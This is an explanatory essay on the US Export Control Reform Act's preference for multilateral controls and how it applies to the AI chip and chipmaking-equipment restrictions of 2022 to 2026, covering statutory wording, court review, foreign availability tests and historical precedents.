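# The US Export Control Reform Act's preference for multilateral controls and the AI chip restrictions of 2022 to 2025

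## Export controls, AI chips and the countries that supply them

Export controls are government restrictions on sending goods, software or technical know-how to other countries. The United States rarely used them in peacetime before the 1940s. In 1949, Congress set up the first comprehensive peacetime system, with the Soviet Union in mind. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA, or the Act) now governs exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. In it, Congress expressed the view that controls work best when several countries impose them. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, before the other countries that build such machines had agreed to do the same.

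### What a licence requirement does

*The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) defines dual-use goods as commodities, software or technologies with both civilian and military applications. Advanced processors are a clear example because the same chip can rank videos for a social media company or run simulations for a weapons laboratory. Most weapons fall under a different law, and the State Department licenses their export.

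The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the dual-use system. It writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations, and decides on licence applications. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application, and a department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through a series of committees and finally to the President. BIS does not always draft its own rules. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule that BIS issued in November 2026, according to its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

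A licence requirement means that an exporter must get permission before shipping a given item to a given destination or customer. Most US exports need no licence. When one is required, the exporter's chances depend on the review policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published for that kind of sale. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start from refusal, and many companies do not bother to apply. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China, and BIS expected this to bring about 100 more applications a year. The chips still required a licence. News reports that Washington has "banned" or "allowed" a chip often describe a change in review policy like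 this one.

The licence requirement also applies to goods that have already left the United States. If a trader in Malaysia resells a controlled American chip to a Chinese buyer, US law treats the sale as a "reexport", and the trader needs a US licence.

BIS decides which sales need a licence based on the item, the buyer and the intended use. Its Commerce Control List sets out goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics, with a classification number and a reason for control. AI chips come mainly under number 3A090. Its Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm, in 2019, and exporters have since needed a licence to sell it even ordinary items that they could ship freely to other Chinese customers. BIS can also require a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, for instance use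 it in a weapons programme.

Companies can get around both lists. A chip designer can build a product that falls just short of a technical threshold, and a company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with another name. To deal with subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the restrictions in September 2025 to firms at least half owned by listed companies, but it suspended the change in November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

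### From AI training to chipmaking machines

A large AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly makes small corrections to those numbers until its outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a computer can split into many small calculations and do at the same time. Ordinary processors are poor at this, but graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar AI chips do thousands of these calculations in parallel. Developers of leading models link tens of thousands of these chips and run them for weeks or months.

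A developer with weaker chips can still train a model, but needs more chips, more electricity and more time to move data between them. Processing speed, memory speed and the speed of connections to other chips therefore all matter. BIS measures processing speed as "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

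Such a chip is hard to make. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes the process. A manufacturer shapes a semiconductor such as silicon into a thin wafer, coats it, exposes it to ultraviolet light to transfer a pattern, and etches the pattern to form transistors, the switches that do the computing. One wafer can hold hundreds of circuits and billions of transistors. The process can take two months and thousands of steps. A factory costs billions of dollars, and a single machine can cost more than $100 million.

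Lithography, the exposure step, largely determines how small the transistors can be. The older kind of machine uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, though manufacturers can make quite advanced chips with it by exposing the same layer several times. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength and allows finer patterns in a single exposure. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines.

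The table shows the main suppliers at each stage.

| Stage | United States | Netherlands | Japan | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD | | | Huawei (China) |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence | | | Siemens (Germany) |
| Manufacture of advanced processors | Intel | | | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Micron | | | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) |
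| Lithography machines | | ASML | Nikon, Canon | |
| Wafer coating and developing machines | | | Tokyo Electron, Screen | |
| Etching and deposition machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron | Naura, AMEC (China) |
| Inspection and measurement machines | KLA | | Lasertec | |

The United States could restrict AI chips on its own more easily than the machines used to make chips. In 2022 American firms designed the leading AI chips on the open market, and no company in an allied country was ready to replace Nvidia. But a Chinese factory that could no longer buy machines from Lam Research could turn to Japan's Tokyo Electron for many of the same steps, and it already bought lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. Without Dutch and Japanese cooperation, the United States could stop its own companies from selling and still leave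 much of the trade open.

Nvidia's chips are American mainly in design, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. US officials control these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on some American tools or software, so BIS can use the rule to control chips that never enter the United States. Allied governments care about the rule because BIS can also use versions of it against foreign makers of chipmaking equipment.

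### Acting alone and acting together

A control is unilateral when one country imposes it without matching controls by other suppliers. The US chip rule of October 2022 was unilateral when BIS announced it. A plurilateral control is one that a chosen group of countries coordinates. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, the United States and 37 other countries committed to similar export controls on Russia and Belarus. A multilateral control comes from a standing regime that is open in principle to any state that meets its conditions. The relevant regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, whose members agree by consensus on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods to control.

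Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, draws the same line between open regimes and closed groups, and warns that the meaning of "multilateral" has changed. During the Cold War, NATO members, Japan and Australia coordinated their restrictions on communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It was a closed and largely secret body, set up against particular states, and would now be called plurilateral. Congress used the word "multilateral" in ECRA, and a deal among three governments fits the Act more easily if the word is read in its older, looser sense. None of these arrangements, open or closed, has legally bound its members, and each government writes and enforces its own controls.

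The two usual reasons for coordinating are effectiveness and cost. If a comparable foreign item exists in large enough quantities, which export lawyers call foreign availability, the target buys elsewhere. Foreign competitors may also make the sales that US firms have had to give up, which is known as backfilling, and customers may come to regard American suppliers as unreliable. The effectiveness argument is close to common sense, but the cost argument has less measurement behind it than its popularity suggests. Casey found few empirical studies of the overall economic effect of export controls, and an earlier survey by the Congressional Research Service found estimates of the direct annual loss that ranged from 0.007 to 0.2 percent of US output.

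How much a country gives up by acting alone also depends on its aim. It can act by itself if it only wants to show disapproval or keep its own companies out of a trade it finds objectionable. To deny a technology to a determined buyer, it needs the other suppliers to cooperate, unless it is the only source. BIS presented the October 2022 rule as denial, a way to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced chips and manufacture its own. But acting first can also lead hesitant suppliers to follow, and Casey uses this rule as an example. A few months after the United States acted, press reports said that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to similar restrictions.

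### The rules in order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has widened the chip controls since 2022 "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The sharpest reversal concerned the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in its last days to create a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Industry, US partners and US allies protested. The Trump administration announced within four months that it would not enforce the framework, but most of the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

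- 13 August 2018: President Trump signs ECRA.
- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- 17 October 2023: BIS tightens the chip thresholds and requires licences for more countries.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory, more chipmaking equipment and 140 names on the Entity List.
- 13 January 2025: BIS releases the AI diffusion framework.
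- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the framework.
- July 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it will license sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that it had restricted in April.
- November 2025: BIS suspends its September rule on subsidiaries of listed companies.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review.
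- 19 November 2026: BIS rescinds most of the diffusion framework and restricts remote access to AI chips by Chinese companies.

Under the H200 decision announced in December, the US government was to receive a 25 percent fee in exchange for allowing sales of the chip to China, according to an account on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' client alerts. The restrictions of 2022 to 2024 had been based on the argument that such chips were too dangerous to sell to China at all.

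Congress wrote a preference for multilateral controls into the Act in 2018, but four years later the executive branch began its most ambitious use of the Act alone. How far the chip controls departed from the Act, and whether that matters, may depend on the product. China had no equal substitute for Nvidia's processors in 2022, while some etching machines were also sold by a Japanese firm. It also depends on whether a control still counts as unilateral once the United States has applied its rules to foreign factories, or used its influence over allied governments, to get the other suppliers to restrict their sales too.

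## What the Act says about acting alone, and how firmly it binds

Most of ECRA's preference for multilateral controls is in section 4811, a statement of policy about what export controls are for and how the government should use them. Sections 4812, 4813 and 4817 give the President and the departments their powers and duties, and three of those duties concern other countries or foreign suppliers. The language about cooperation is stronger in the statement of policy than in the duties. Congress has not amended section 4811 since 2018, according to the current U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

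### The preference and its wording

Under paragraph (4) of section 4811, the United States is to join "multilateral organizations and agreements" on export controls and "take all the necessary steps" to get other governments to adopt and enforce controls that fit US policy. Congress also stated in paragraph (5) that export controls "should be coordinated with the multilateral export control regimes" and that multilateral controls "are most effective".

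In the first sentence of paragraph (6), Congress observes that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" are generally "less effective" in keeping those items from buyers. Congress did not call such controls futile, and they can still delay a buyer, raise the price or leave the buyer with a worse product. The sentence doesn't cover items that only American companies make, so it applies to AI chips only if comparable chips were on sale elsewhere.

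The second sentence is harder to interpret. Congress wrote that unilateral controls "should be limited for purposes of protecting specific" US security and foreign policy interests. People usually limit something *to* a purpose, so "limited for" is ambiguous. Congress may have wanted the government to keep unilateral controls few, or to use them only for specific security or foreign policy interests and not, for example, to help American firms against foreign rivals. The doubt about effectiveness in the preceding sentence supports the first reading, while the words "purposes" and "specific" support the second. A large programme of unilateral chip controls would be hard to reconcile with an instruction to keep such controls few. It could meet a test of purpose fairly easily, provided that each rule addressed a definite threat, such as a foreign military's use of AI.

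In *Out of Control*, a comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, Teter (2026) proposes a narrower test, reading the sentence as a requirement of careful targeting. On this reading, BIS may act alone against a short list of dangerous companies or a defined list of dangerous products, but may not stop thousands of companies from buying consumer goods. Teter objects mainly to the versions of the foreign direct product rule that apply to companies on the Entity List. Teter says these can cover a foreign-made car or games console because the factory that made it relies on US technology. The advanced chip rules define the product by its performance, so they come closer to what Teter would accept.

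But Teter also overstates the text by writing that the statute "explicitly requires" narrow targeting. Congress used "should" for unilateral controls in paragraph (6), even though it wrote in paragraph (3) of the same section that the effect of controls on US technological leadership "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis".

The Act also leaves "multilateral export control regime" undefined. Section 4801 of the U.S. Code defines 14 terms, among them "dual-use", "item" and "reexport", but not this one, and sections 4811 and 4817 use the phrase without defining it. Section 4817 refers to the lists of technologies that the regimes control, which suggests a standing body with a shared list, like the Wassenaar Arrangement. Paragraph (2)(E) of section 4811 mentions "international agreements and arrangements, including multilateral export control regimes", so Congress evidently thought of the regimes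 as one kind of arrangement among several. A deal among three governments is probably not a regime in this sense. It is still an arrangement, and the government can cite it as cooperation, but it is not clear that it counts as one of the multilateral controls that Congress called "most effective".

### Three duties

Section 4812(b)(3) requires the President to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments and multilateral organizations" in imposing controls consistent with the American ones "to the extent possible". The word "shall" makes this a duty, but only a duty to try, so a President who made a serious effort and was refused would have complied. Direct talks with the Japanese or Dutch government count, because Congress named "other governments" separately from "multilateral organizations".

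The provision does not require diplomacy to come first. Its wording slightly favors the opposite order, since it calls for other governments to bring their systems into line with "the controls imposed" by the United States. That phrase most naturally describes an American control that already exists and that US officials are asking others to match. An administration that restricts exports in October and negotiates over the winter therefore complies with the provision.

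Section 4813(a)(6) requires the Secretary of Commerce to "establish a process" for assessing foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign item is good and plentiful enough to defeat a US control or the refusal of a licence. The Act does not require the Secretary to make this assessment before imposing a control, or to lift a control when a good foreign substitute turns up. The process need only include "a mechanism to address that disparity", which the U.S. Code does not describe. BIS could address a disparity by dropping its control, by persuading the foreign government to restrict its own supplier, or by extending US rules to the foreign product. The last two would widen the restriction.

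Section 4817 comes closest to putting a time limit on acting alone. It sets up a procedure for "emerging and foundational technologies", often called Section 1758 technologies after the section's number in the original Act. The U.S. Code lays it out in stages:

1. Several departments together identify technologies that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not already cover. They must take into account the development of the technology abroad, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. They must also invite public comment.
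2. The Secretary of Commerce controls the technology, and must at least require a licence for countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of them.
3. The Secretary of State "shall propose" that the relevant regimes add the technology to their lists.
4. If a regime has not added it within three years of the proposal, the head of the responsible agency "may determine" whether national security concerns justify keeping the unilateral control.

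The control does not lapse after three years, and the word "may" in the last step means the agency head need not decide anything. Congress also set no deadline for the State Department to make its proposal, so the three years can start late or never start. The biggest gap is that the procedure covers only technologies that the departments have identified under section 4817. If BIS restricts a chip under its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813, section 4817 does not require the State Department to propose anything, and no three-year period begins.

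BIS could have used this procedure for chips. The 14 candidate categories it put out for public comment in November 2018 included artificial intelligence, advanced computing and microprocessor technology. Some chipmaking technology followed a similar path, with multilateral agreement coming before the US control. According to Fergusson and colleagues, Wassenaar members agreed in 2019 to control both software for designing the masks used in EUV lithography and technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre production. BIS added the two items to US rules in October 2020 and described them as emerging technologies.

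### What Congress required before 2018

Earlier export control laws set stricter conditions for restricting goods that buyers could get elsewhere. By the late 1960s, US restrictions on trade with communist countries were tighter than those the allies had agreed in CoCom, and American companies complained of losing sales to European and Japanese competitors. Congress responded with the Export Administration Act of 1969, which still let the President restrict goods available from other countries but required the administration to report its reasons to Congress.

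Fergusson and colleagues quote a passage from that year's House hearings about a dispute still familiar today. Officials would refuse a licence because the American product was better than the foreign one. Companies replied that customers came to them for that very reason, and that they would lose the market for good if they waited until competitors had caught up.

The *Export Administration Act of 1979* (1979), as enacted, limited national security controls on items available abroad. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a target country could get a foreign item in sufficient quantity and quality to make a licence requirement ineffective, the Secretary could no longer require the licence. The President could override this by determining that lifting the control would harm national security. The Secretary then had to publish the determination, its basis and an estimate of the economic impact,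 and the President had to begin negotiations with the foreign governments concerned to eliminate the supply. An applicant's uncorroborated word was not enough to prove foreign availability.

The 1979 Act also had a rule about when to use the stricter kind of licence, which authorised a single export at a time. "To the maximum extent practicable", and consistent with national security, the Secretary was to require it in only three situations:

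- A multilateral agreement, "formal or informal", called for the parties' approval of the export.
- Other nations did not have comparable capabilities.
- The United States was seeking the agreement of other suppliers and needed a control in the meantime.

These conditions would have fit the situation in 2022 fairly well. The government could have defended controls on leading AI chips by arguing that no other country had comparable chips. It could have defended controls on chipmaking equipment as a temporary measure during talks with Japan and the Netherlands. But it would have had to make the case separately for each product.

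Congress even required the President to determine, before imposing a foreign policy control, that "reasonable efforts" had been made to achieve its purpose through negotiations or other means. The President also had to consider how other countries would react.

| | 1979 Act, as enacted | ECRA |
|---|---|---|
| If a comparable foreign item is available | The national security licence requirement ends, unless the President overrides | Commerce must have a process to assess availability and "a mechanism to address that disparity" |
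| Negotiations | Required when the President keeps a national security control despite foreign supply; required before a foreign policy control | The President must seek cooperation, in no set order |
| Periodic review | Every year for unilateral national security controls, every three years for those kept with other countries | An agency head may review a Section 1758 control after three years without action by a regime |
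| Explanation | Published reasons and economic estimate for an override | Advance notice of rule changes to two committees of Congress, with reasons |
| Duration | Foreign policy controls end after a year unless the President extends them | No yearly expiry, and the Act itself is permanent |

ECRA kept the test of comparable quality and sufficient quantity, but removed the legal result that used to follow from it. The Act still includes a duty to seek cooperation, but it dropped the requirement to try negotiation first and the more frequent review of unilateral controls.

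These omissions removed less than the table suggests. The 1979 Act let the President override a finding of foreign availability, and it had expired for the last time in 2001. Presidents then kept the regulations in force under an emergency powers law until 2018. ECRA preserved those regulations, including a procedure for claims of foreign availability, until BIS chose to change them. Even so, Congress clearly worked from the 1979 text when it wrote ECRA, since both Acts contain the instruction to use controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy". When Congress copies one sentence from an old law and leaves out the next, courts tend to assume the omission was deliberate, which makes it difficult to read a negotiate-first rule back into ECRA.

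### Why the preference is there

In April 2018, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee met to revise the bill, its chairman, Edward Royce, said the bill "closes gaps in our export controls" that could let technology "like artificial intelligence and advanced semiconductors" reach potential adversaries such as Beijing (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, 2018). This is a reason for stronger controls, but it does not explain a preference for joint ones.

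The bill's later history supports the same reading. By 26 June, the export control text had become one title of a larger bill on screening foreign investment (Congressional Record, 2018). The House Financial Services Committee's report on that bill, *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (2018), gives the bill's purpose as guarding more effectively against the security risks of certain foreign investments. Congress passed both reforms in August as part of the annual defence act.

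The preference more likely comes from the older statutes. Since 1969, lawmakers had worried about controls that other suppliers did not share. Congress restated that worry as policy in ECRA, a law whose supporters mainly wanted to keep technology from China. This may explain why the statement of policy warmly endorses cooperation while the duties are so loose. Royce's remark also makes it harder to treat chips as a case Congress did not foresee, since at least one of the bill's leading supporters had advanced semiconductors in mind. Congress neither exempted them from the preference nor required allies to agree before the US controlled them.

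### Could paragraph (11) make the preference binding?

The best argument that the policy is a binding limit rests on paragraph (11), the last in section 4811, which allows the government to use its authority "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in paragraphs (1) to (10). Read literally, this means that every control must advance every objective, including coordination with the regimes and restraint in acting alone. A unilateral control on a machine that Japanese companies also sell would then be unlawful unless it helped coordination.

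If a control had to serve all ten paragraphs, almost every other control would be unlawful too. The paragraphs also cover human rights, the ability of NATO forces to work together, the defence industrial base and the prompt updating of control lists. A licence requirement for police equipment may protect human rights, but it does not help NATO forces work together. Congress cannot have meant to create a detailed licensing system and forbid nearly all use of it in the same law.

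One alternative is to apply the sentence to the system as a whole, so that officials could not pursue one objective while ignoring the rest. A single unilateral control would then be lawful, but an administration that made no attempt at coordination over several years would be in breach. Another alternative is to read the sentence as allowing the government to use export controls only for the listed objectives. The 1979 Act had a rule of this kind, under which the government could require permission to export only "to carry out the policies set forth" in that Act. But the older rule lacks the words "all of", which would be redundant in the current sentence if it only limited the permitted objectives. Applying the sentence to the whole system is therefore the better reading, although it is also the hardest to enforce, because no particular control would clearly violate it.

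The text gives some further support for treating the policies as more than a preamble. Section 4812 twice describes the President's authority as a means to carry out "the policy set forth in paragraphs (1) through (10)", and the phrase "may be exercised only" in paragraph (11) reads as a limit. But paragraph (11) cannot make the other paragraphs stricter. If paragraph (6) requires only that unilateral controls serve specific security interests, a chip rule that serves such an interest furthers that objective, even when the United States acts alone.

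### What a court can do

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts what officials do under ECRA, with exceptions for certain penalties, from the rule-making and judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on federal agency procedure. BIS can therefore issue a chip rule without publishing a draft for comment. A chipmaker that believes BIS has misread the statute generally cannot sue under the APA, as it could in most other fields, and it cannot ask a judge to strike the rule down as arbitrary.

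The 1979 Act already contained this exemption. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described that Act as the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from APA judicial review. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that the earlier law also had a clause on public participation in rule-making, but Congress left that clause out of section 4821.

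A company can still claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided two such cases under ECRA, both in the government's favor.

The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) concerned penalties. BIS had accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts and equipment to listed organisations in France and Pakistan, and FedEx had settled for $500,000. It then sued, arguing that the department could not hold it liable for aiding violations without proof that it knew of them. FedEx asked for a fairly ordinary standard of review, on the ground that Congress had barred only APA lawsuits and not all lawsuits. The judges answered that this would restore the review Congress had taken away. A challenger must show that the agency "plainly and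 openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand", not merely that it misread a statute.

The D.C. Circuit considered more of the Act in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour, which the company denies. The company had a reasonable argument from the text. Section 4813(a)(2), which creates the list, refers to threats such as weapons proliferation, terrorism and hostile military programmes, while human rights appear only in another part of the statement of policy.

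The judges were not persuaded, relying on section 4813(a)(16), which lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" unless some law prohibits it. They reasoned that because protecting human rights is one of the stated purposes of export controls, listing abusers helps to carry out the Act. They added that courts owe the executive extra deference when a statute concerns foreign affairs and national security. Because the company had asked for a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that its claim was unlikely to succeed.

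To win, a challenger must show that the agency violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The preference for multilateral controls does badly on this test:

- The limit on unilateral controls in paragraph (6) is not mandatory, because Congress wrote "should".
- The duty to seek cooperation is mandatory but vague, and a challenger would have to show that the government had made next to no effort.
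- The duty to set up a foreign availability process is more definite, since a judge can see whether a process exists. But a company that won on this point would get a process and would still face the control.
- Paragraph (11) has mandatory wording, but its meaning is too uncertain to amount to a clear prohibition.

The reasoning in *Changji Esquel* further weakens the argument from paragraph (11). The judges treated one purpose, human rights, as sufficient, and did not discuss paragraph (11) when they interpreted the statute. If they had read it literally, they would have had to ask whether listing a textile mill also advanced all the other objectives. The question remains open, but a literal reading is hard to reconcile with the court's approach.

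Teter thinks that the court misread the Act, and that judges elsewhere could limit the decision to human rights cases, since human rights are an express purpose of the Act and listing a particular abuser is a limited measure with a specific goal. Teter nevertheless calls such a claim "possible, but difficult". The remaining options are no more promising. A company could argue that Congress delegated power without any real standard to guide its use, but courts rarely accept this. It could also contest a penalty or demand compensation for lost property value, but winning either case would not necessarily remove the rule.

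The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) probably helps challengers less than it appears to. It ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, sees a particular risk for BIS, which relies on broad terms such as "national security" to justify additions to the Entity List. But the Court based its decision on the APA's judicial review provisions, which section 4821 makes inapplicable to ECRA. The D.C. Circuit had also said in both 2022 cases that *ultra vires* review was harder on challengers than *Chevron*. The end of *Chevron* may make judges less willing in general to accept the government's interpretations, but it does not relax the *ultra vires* standard that FedEx and Changji Esquel failed to meet.

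### What Congress can do

Because the courts have little role, Congress is the main body that can hold an administration to the preference. Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee in advance of any proposed change to the export regulations, and to explain its "intent and rationale". The provision does not give the committees power to block the change. For Section 1758 technologies, the Commerce Department must also report to several committees at least every 180 days, including on proposals to the regimes. Neither those reports nor the three-year clause covers a chip rule that BIS issues under its general powers.

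U.S. lawmakers have sought more information about export licensing and proposed involving more people in decisions. The House passed a bill that would add a yearly report on licence applications involving certain foreign buyers. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would have a board vote on changes to the export rules, including policies on China's use of civilian technology for military purposes.

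When Congress has legislated on export controls since the first chip rule, it has tended to widen them. In December 2022, two months after that rule, it amended section 4812 to extend the President's control over Americans' work for foreign military and intelligence services, but left the neighboring statement of policy unchanged. That is weak evidence that Congress approved of acting alone, especially since the amendment had nothing to do with chips. The No Technology for Terror Act of April 2024 is stronger evidence, because in it Congress itself ordered a foreign direct product rule for Iran and did not make the rule depend on the agreement of any other supplier. The Act does let the Secretary of Commerce waive the rule in the national interest, and it ends the rule after seven years.

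## When is an item "widely available from foreign sources"?

Congress warned against unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" but did not define the phrase. The closest thing to an official test is part 768 of the export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. BIS wrote it to carry out the 1979 Act, and parts of it are out of date. It still cites that Act as its authority and lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all now in NATO, as "controlled countries" alongside China and North Korea.

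### What part 768 asks

Part 768 divides the test into four criteria: comparable quality, sufficient quantity, a source outside US jurisdiction, and actual availability to the country concerned.

To be of "comparable quality," a foreign item must have the characteristics that the Commerce Control List specifies for the American one. It must also be similar in performance, technological approach, service life, ease of maintenance and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control. A chip that runs trained AI models well but fails too often during months of training might not qualify.

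The supplier must also be able and willing to sell. BIS accepts as evidence sales receipts, a company official's statement that the firm legally can and would sell, or the supplier country's export law if it leaves the item unrestricted. An item also counts as available if the target country makes it. Huawei's chips can therefore defeat a US control on China even if no other country sells chips to China, and no agreement with allies would change that.

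For a "controlled country" such as China, the test treats a quantity as sufficient if it meets the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its military potential. Chinese internet companies almost certainly want far more AI chips than the armed forces do. A modest Chinese output could therefore count as foreign availability even while the commercial market was badly short of chips. BIS could respond that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" blurs the line between companies and military programmes. If the army can draw on any company's computers, national supply is the better measure.

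A company or trade association starts the process by sending BIS evidence. If BIS accepts the evidence as a basis for an assessment, it publishes a notice and consults the Defense and State departments and the intelligence agencies. The Secretary of Commerce then has four months to decide. As in the 1979 Act, a positive finding ends the national security licence requirement unless the President overrides it and negotiates with the supplier's government. Under Part 768, those talks can last six months, and the President can extend them by up to 12 more months if they are going well. If the talks fail, BIS has to remove the requirement.

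ECRA has nothing as strict as that 18-month limit. Part 768 covers only items that BIS controls for national security reasons, and BIS restricts AI chips for "regional stability", which has traditionally counted as a foreign policy reason. Nvidia therefore can't use part 768 to challenge the control on the H200. Makers of chipmaking equipment are slightly better placed because BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added national security controls to the regional stability ones, but a successful petition would remove only the national security control.

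Part 768 is narrower than the Act requires. Section 4813(a)(6) of the U.S. Code requires an assessment process for any item controlled under ECRA, whatever the reason for the control. BIS's rules on supercomputers and advanced chip factories provide a partial substitute. Officials review an application case by case if an unrestricted foreign-made item "performs the same function", as BIS restated in its H200 rule. This can help an exporter get a licence, but it does not require anyone to measure the foreign supply, and the control stays in place.

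### The etching machines of 2014

BIS has used part 768 for chipmaking equipment at least once. In July 2014 SEMI, the equipment makers' trade association, submitted evidence that a Chinese company was making anisotropic plasma dry etchers, machines that cut narrow vertical features into a wafer. Silicon Semiconductor, a trade publication, reported that the petition followed "years of discussion and negotiations".

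The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened an assessment in September. Its staff visited the Chinese manufacturer of the etchers and a chip factory in China that was using one of the machines. The following February, BIS reported in the Federal Register (2015) that China could get etchers of comparable quality, in sufficient quantity, from a Chinese source, and that the control had become ineffective. BIS asked the State Department to propose that the Wassenaar Arrangement drop the item from its list. A later BIS rule made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian buyers.

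The case shows that BIS can settle the question in about seven months when it wants to, partly by investigating on site, and that even a multilateral control can fail the test. The United States and the other Wassenaar members had agreed to control the etchers, but China is not a member and had built its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not appear to have published a foreign availability assessment for any AI chip, or for the tools it has restricted since 2022. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists the year's regulatory actions, and none is such an assessment. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association called for a broader review, a "comprehensive evaluation" of whether the controls were protecting national security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Dept. Should Revisit Chip Controls, Industry Group Says* (2025).

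### Counting what a control denies

An example shows why the size of the foreign supply matters. Suppose a buyer needs 100 machines a year. In case A, the country imposing the control used to supply 90 of them, and its rivals can replace 10 of those. In case B, it used to supply 30, and rivals can replace 25.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales lost by the controlling country | 90 | 30 |
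| Sales its rivals can replace | 10 | 25 |
| Machines denied to the buyer | 80 | 5 |
| Machines the buyer still gets | 20 | 95 |
| Sales lost for each machine denied | 1.1 | 6 |

The control in case A is expensive but achieves its purpose. In case B, the exporter loses six sales to deny the buyer one machine, and most of the money from those sales goes to the exporter's competitors.

Market share alone would not show this. After the control in case A, foreign suppliers have the buyer's whole market because nobody else is selling, yet the buyer is 80 machines short. A control can therefore be working even when domestic or foreign rivals have "taken over" a market.

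The figures also change over time, since a buyer cut off from its main supplier will pay others to expand. Suppose that in case A the rivals add 20 machines a year. The shortage shrinks from 80 to 60, 40, 20 and then zero in the fifth year. Over the five years, the control has denied the buyer 200 machines and the exporter has lost 450 sales, or 2.25 for each machine denied. The exporter now faces competitors with a full-sized factory and experienced customers.

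But some of that expansion might have happened anyway. If the rivals would have taken 10 more sales each year even without the control, the exporter would have sold only 350 machines over the period, so the control has lost it only those sales. Estimates of a control's cost, and the claim that it created the competition, depend heavily on how much the rivals are assumed to have grown without it.

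The number of machines denied also does not show who goes without. If the buyer is a government that can direct the remaining 20 machines to its armed forces, a large shortage may fall entirely on civilian companies. The control would then have failed if its aim was to limit weapons programmes, but succeeded if its aim was to limit the country's whole AI industry.

### Pipelines, satellites and encryption

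The standard example of a failed unilateral control is the US attempt to delay the Soviet gas pipeline. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of equipment for transporting and refining oil and gas. In June 1982 the administration extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign products made with US technology. It thought the pipeline, which would run from Siberia to Western Europe, would make Europe dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow money for weapons.

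European companies defied the rules, and foreign competitors took the business American firms lost, according to *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a paper the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors wrote for the National Academy of Sciences. The US government lifted both sets of restrictions in November 1982. It kept older controls on oil and gas exploration equipment until February 1987, when the Commerce Secretary concluded that their economic burden "clearly outweighed their intended benefits".

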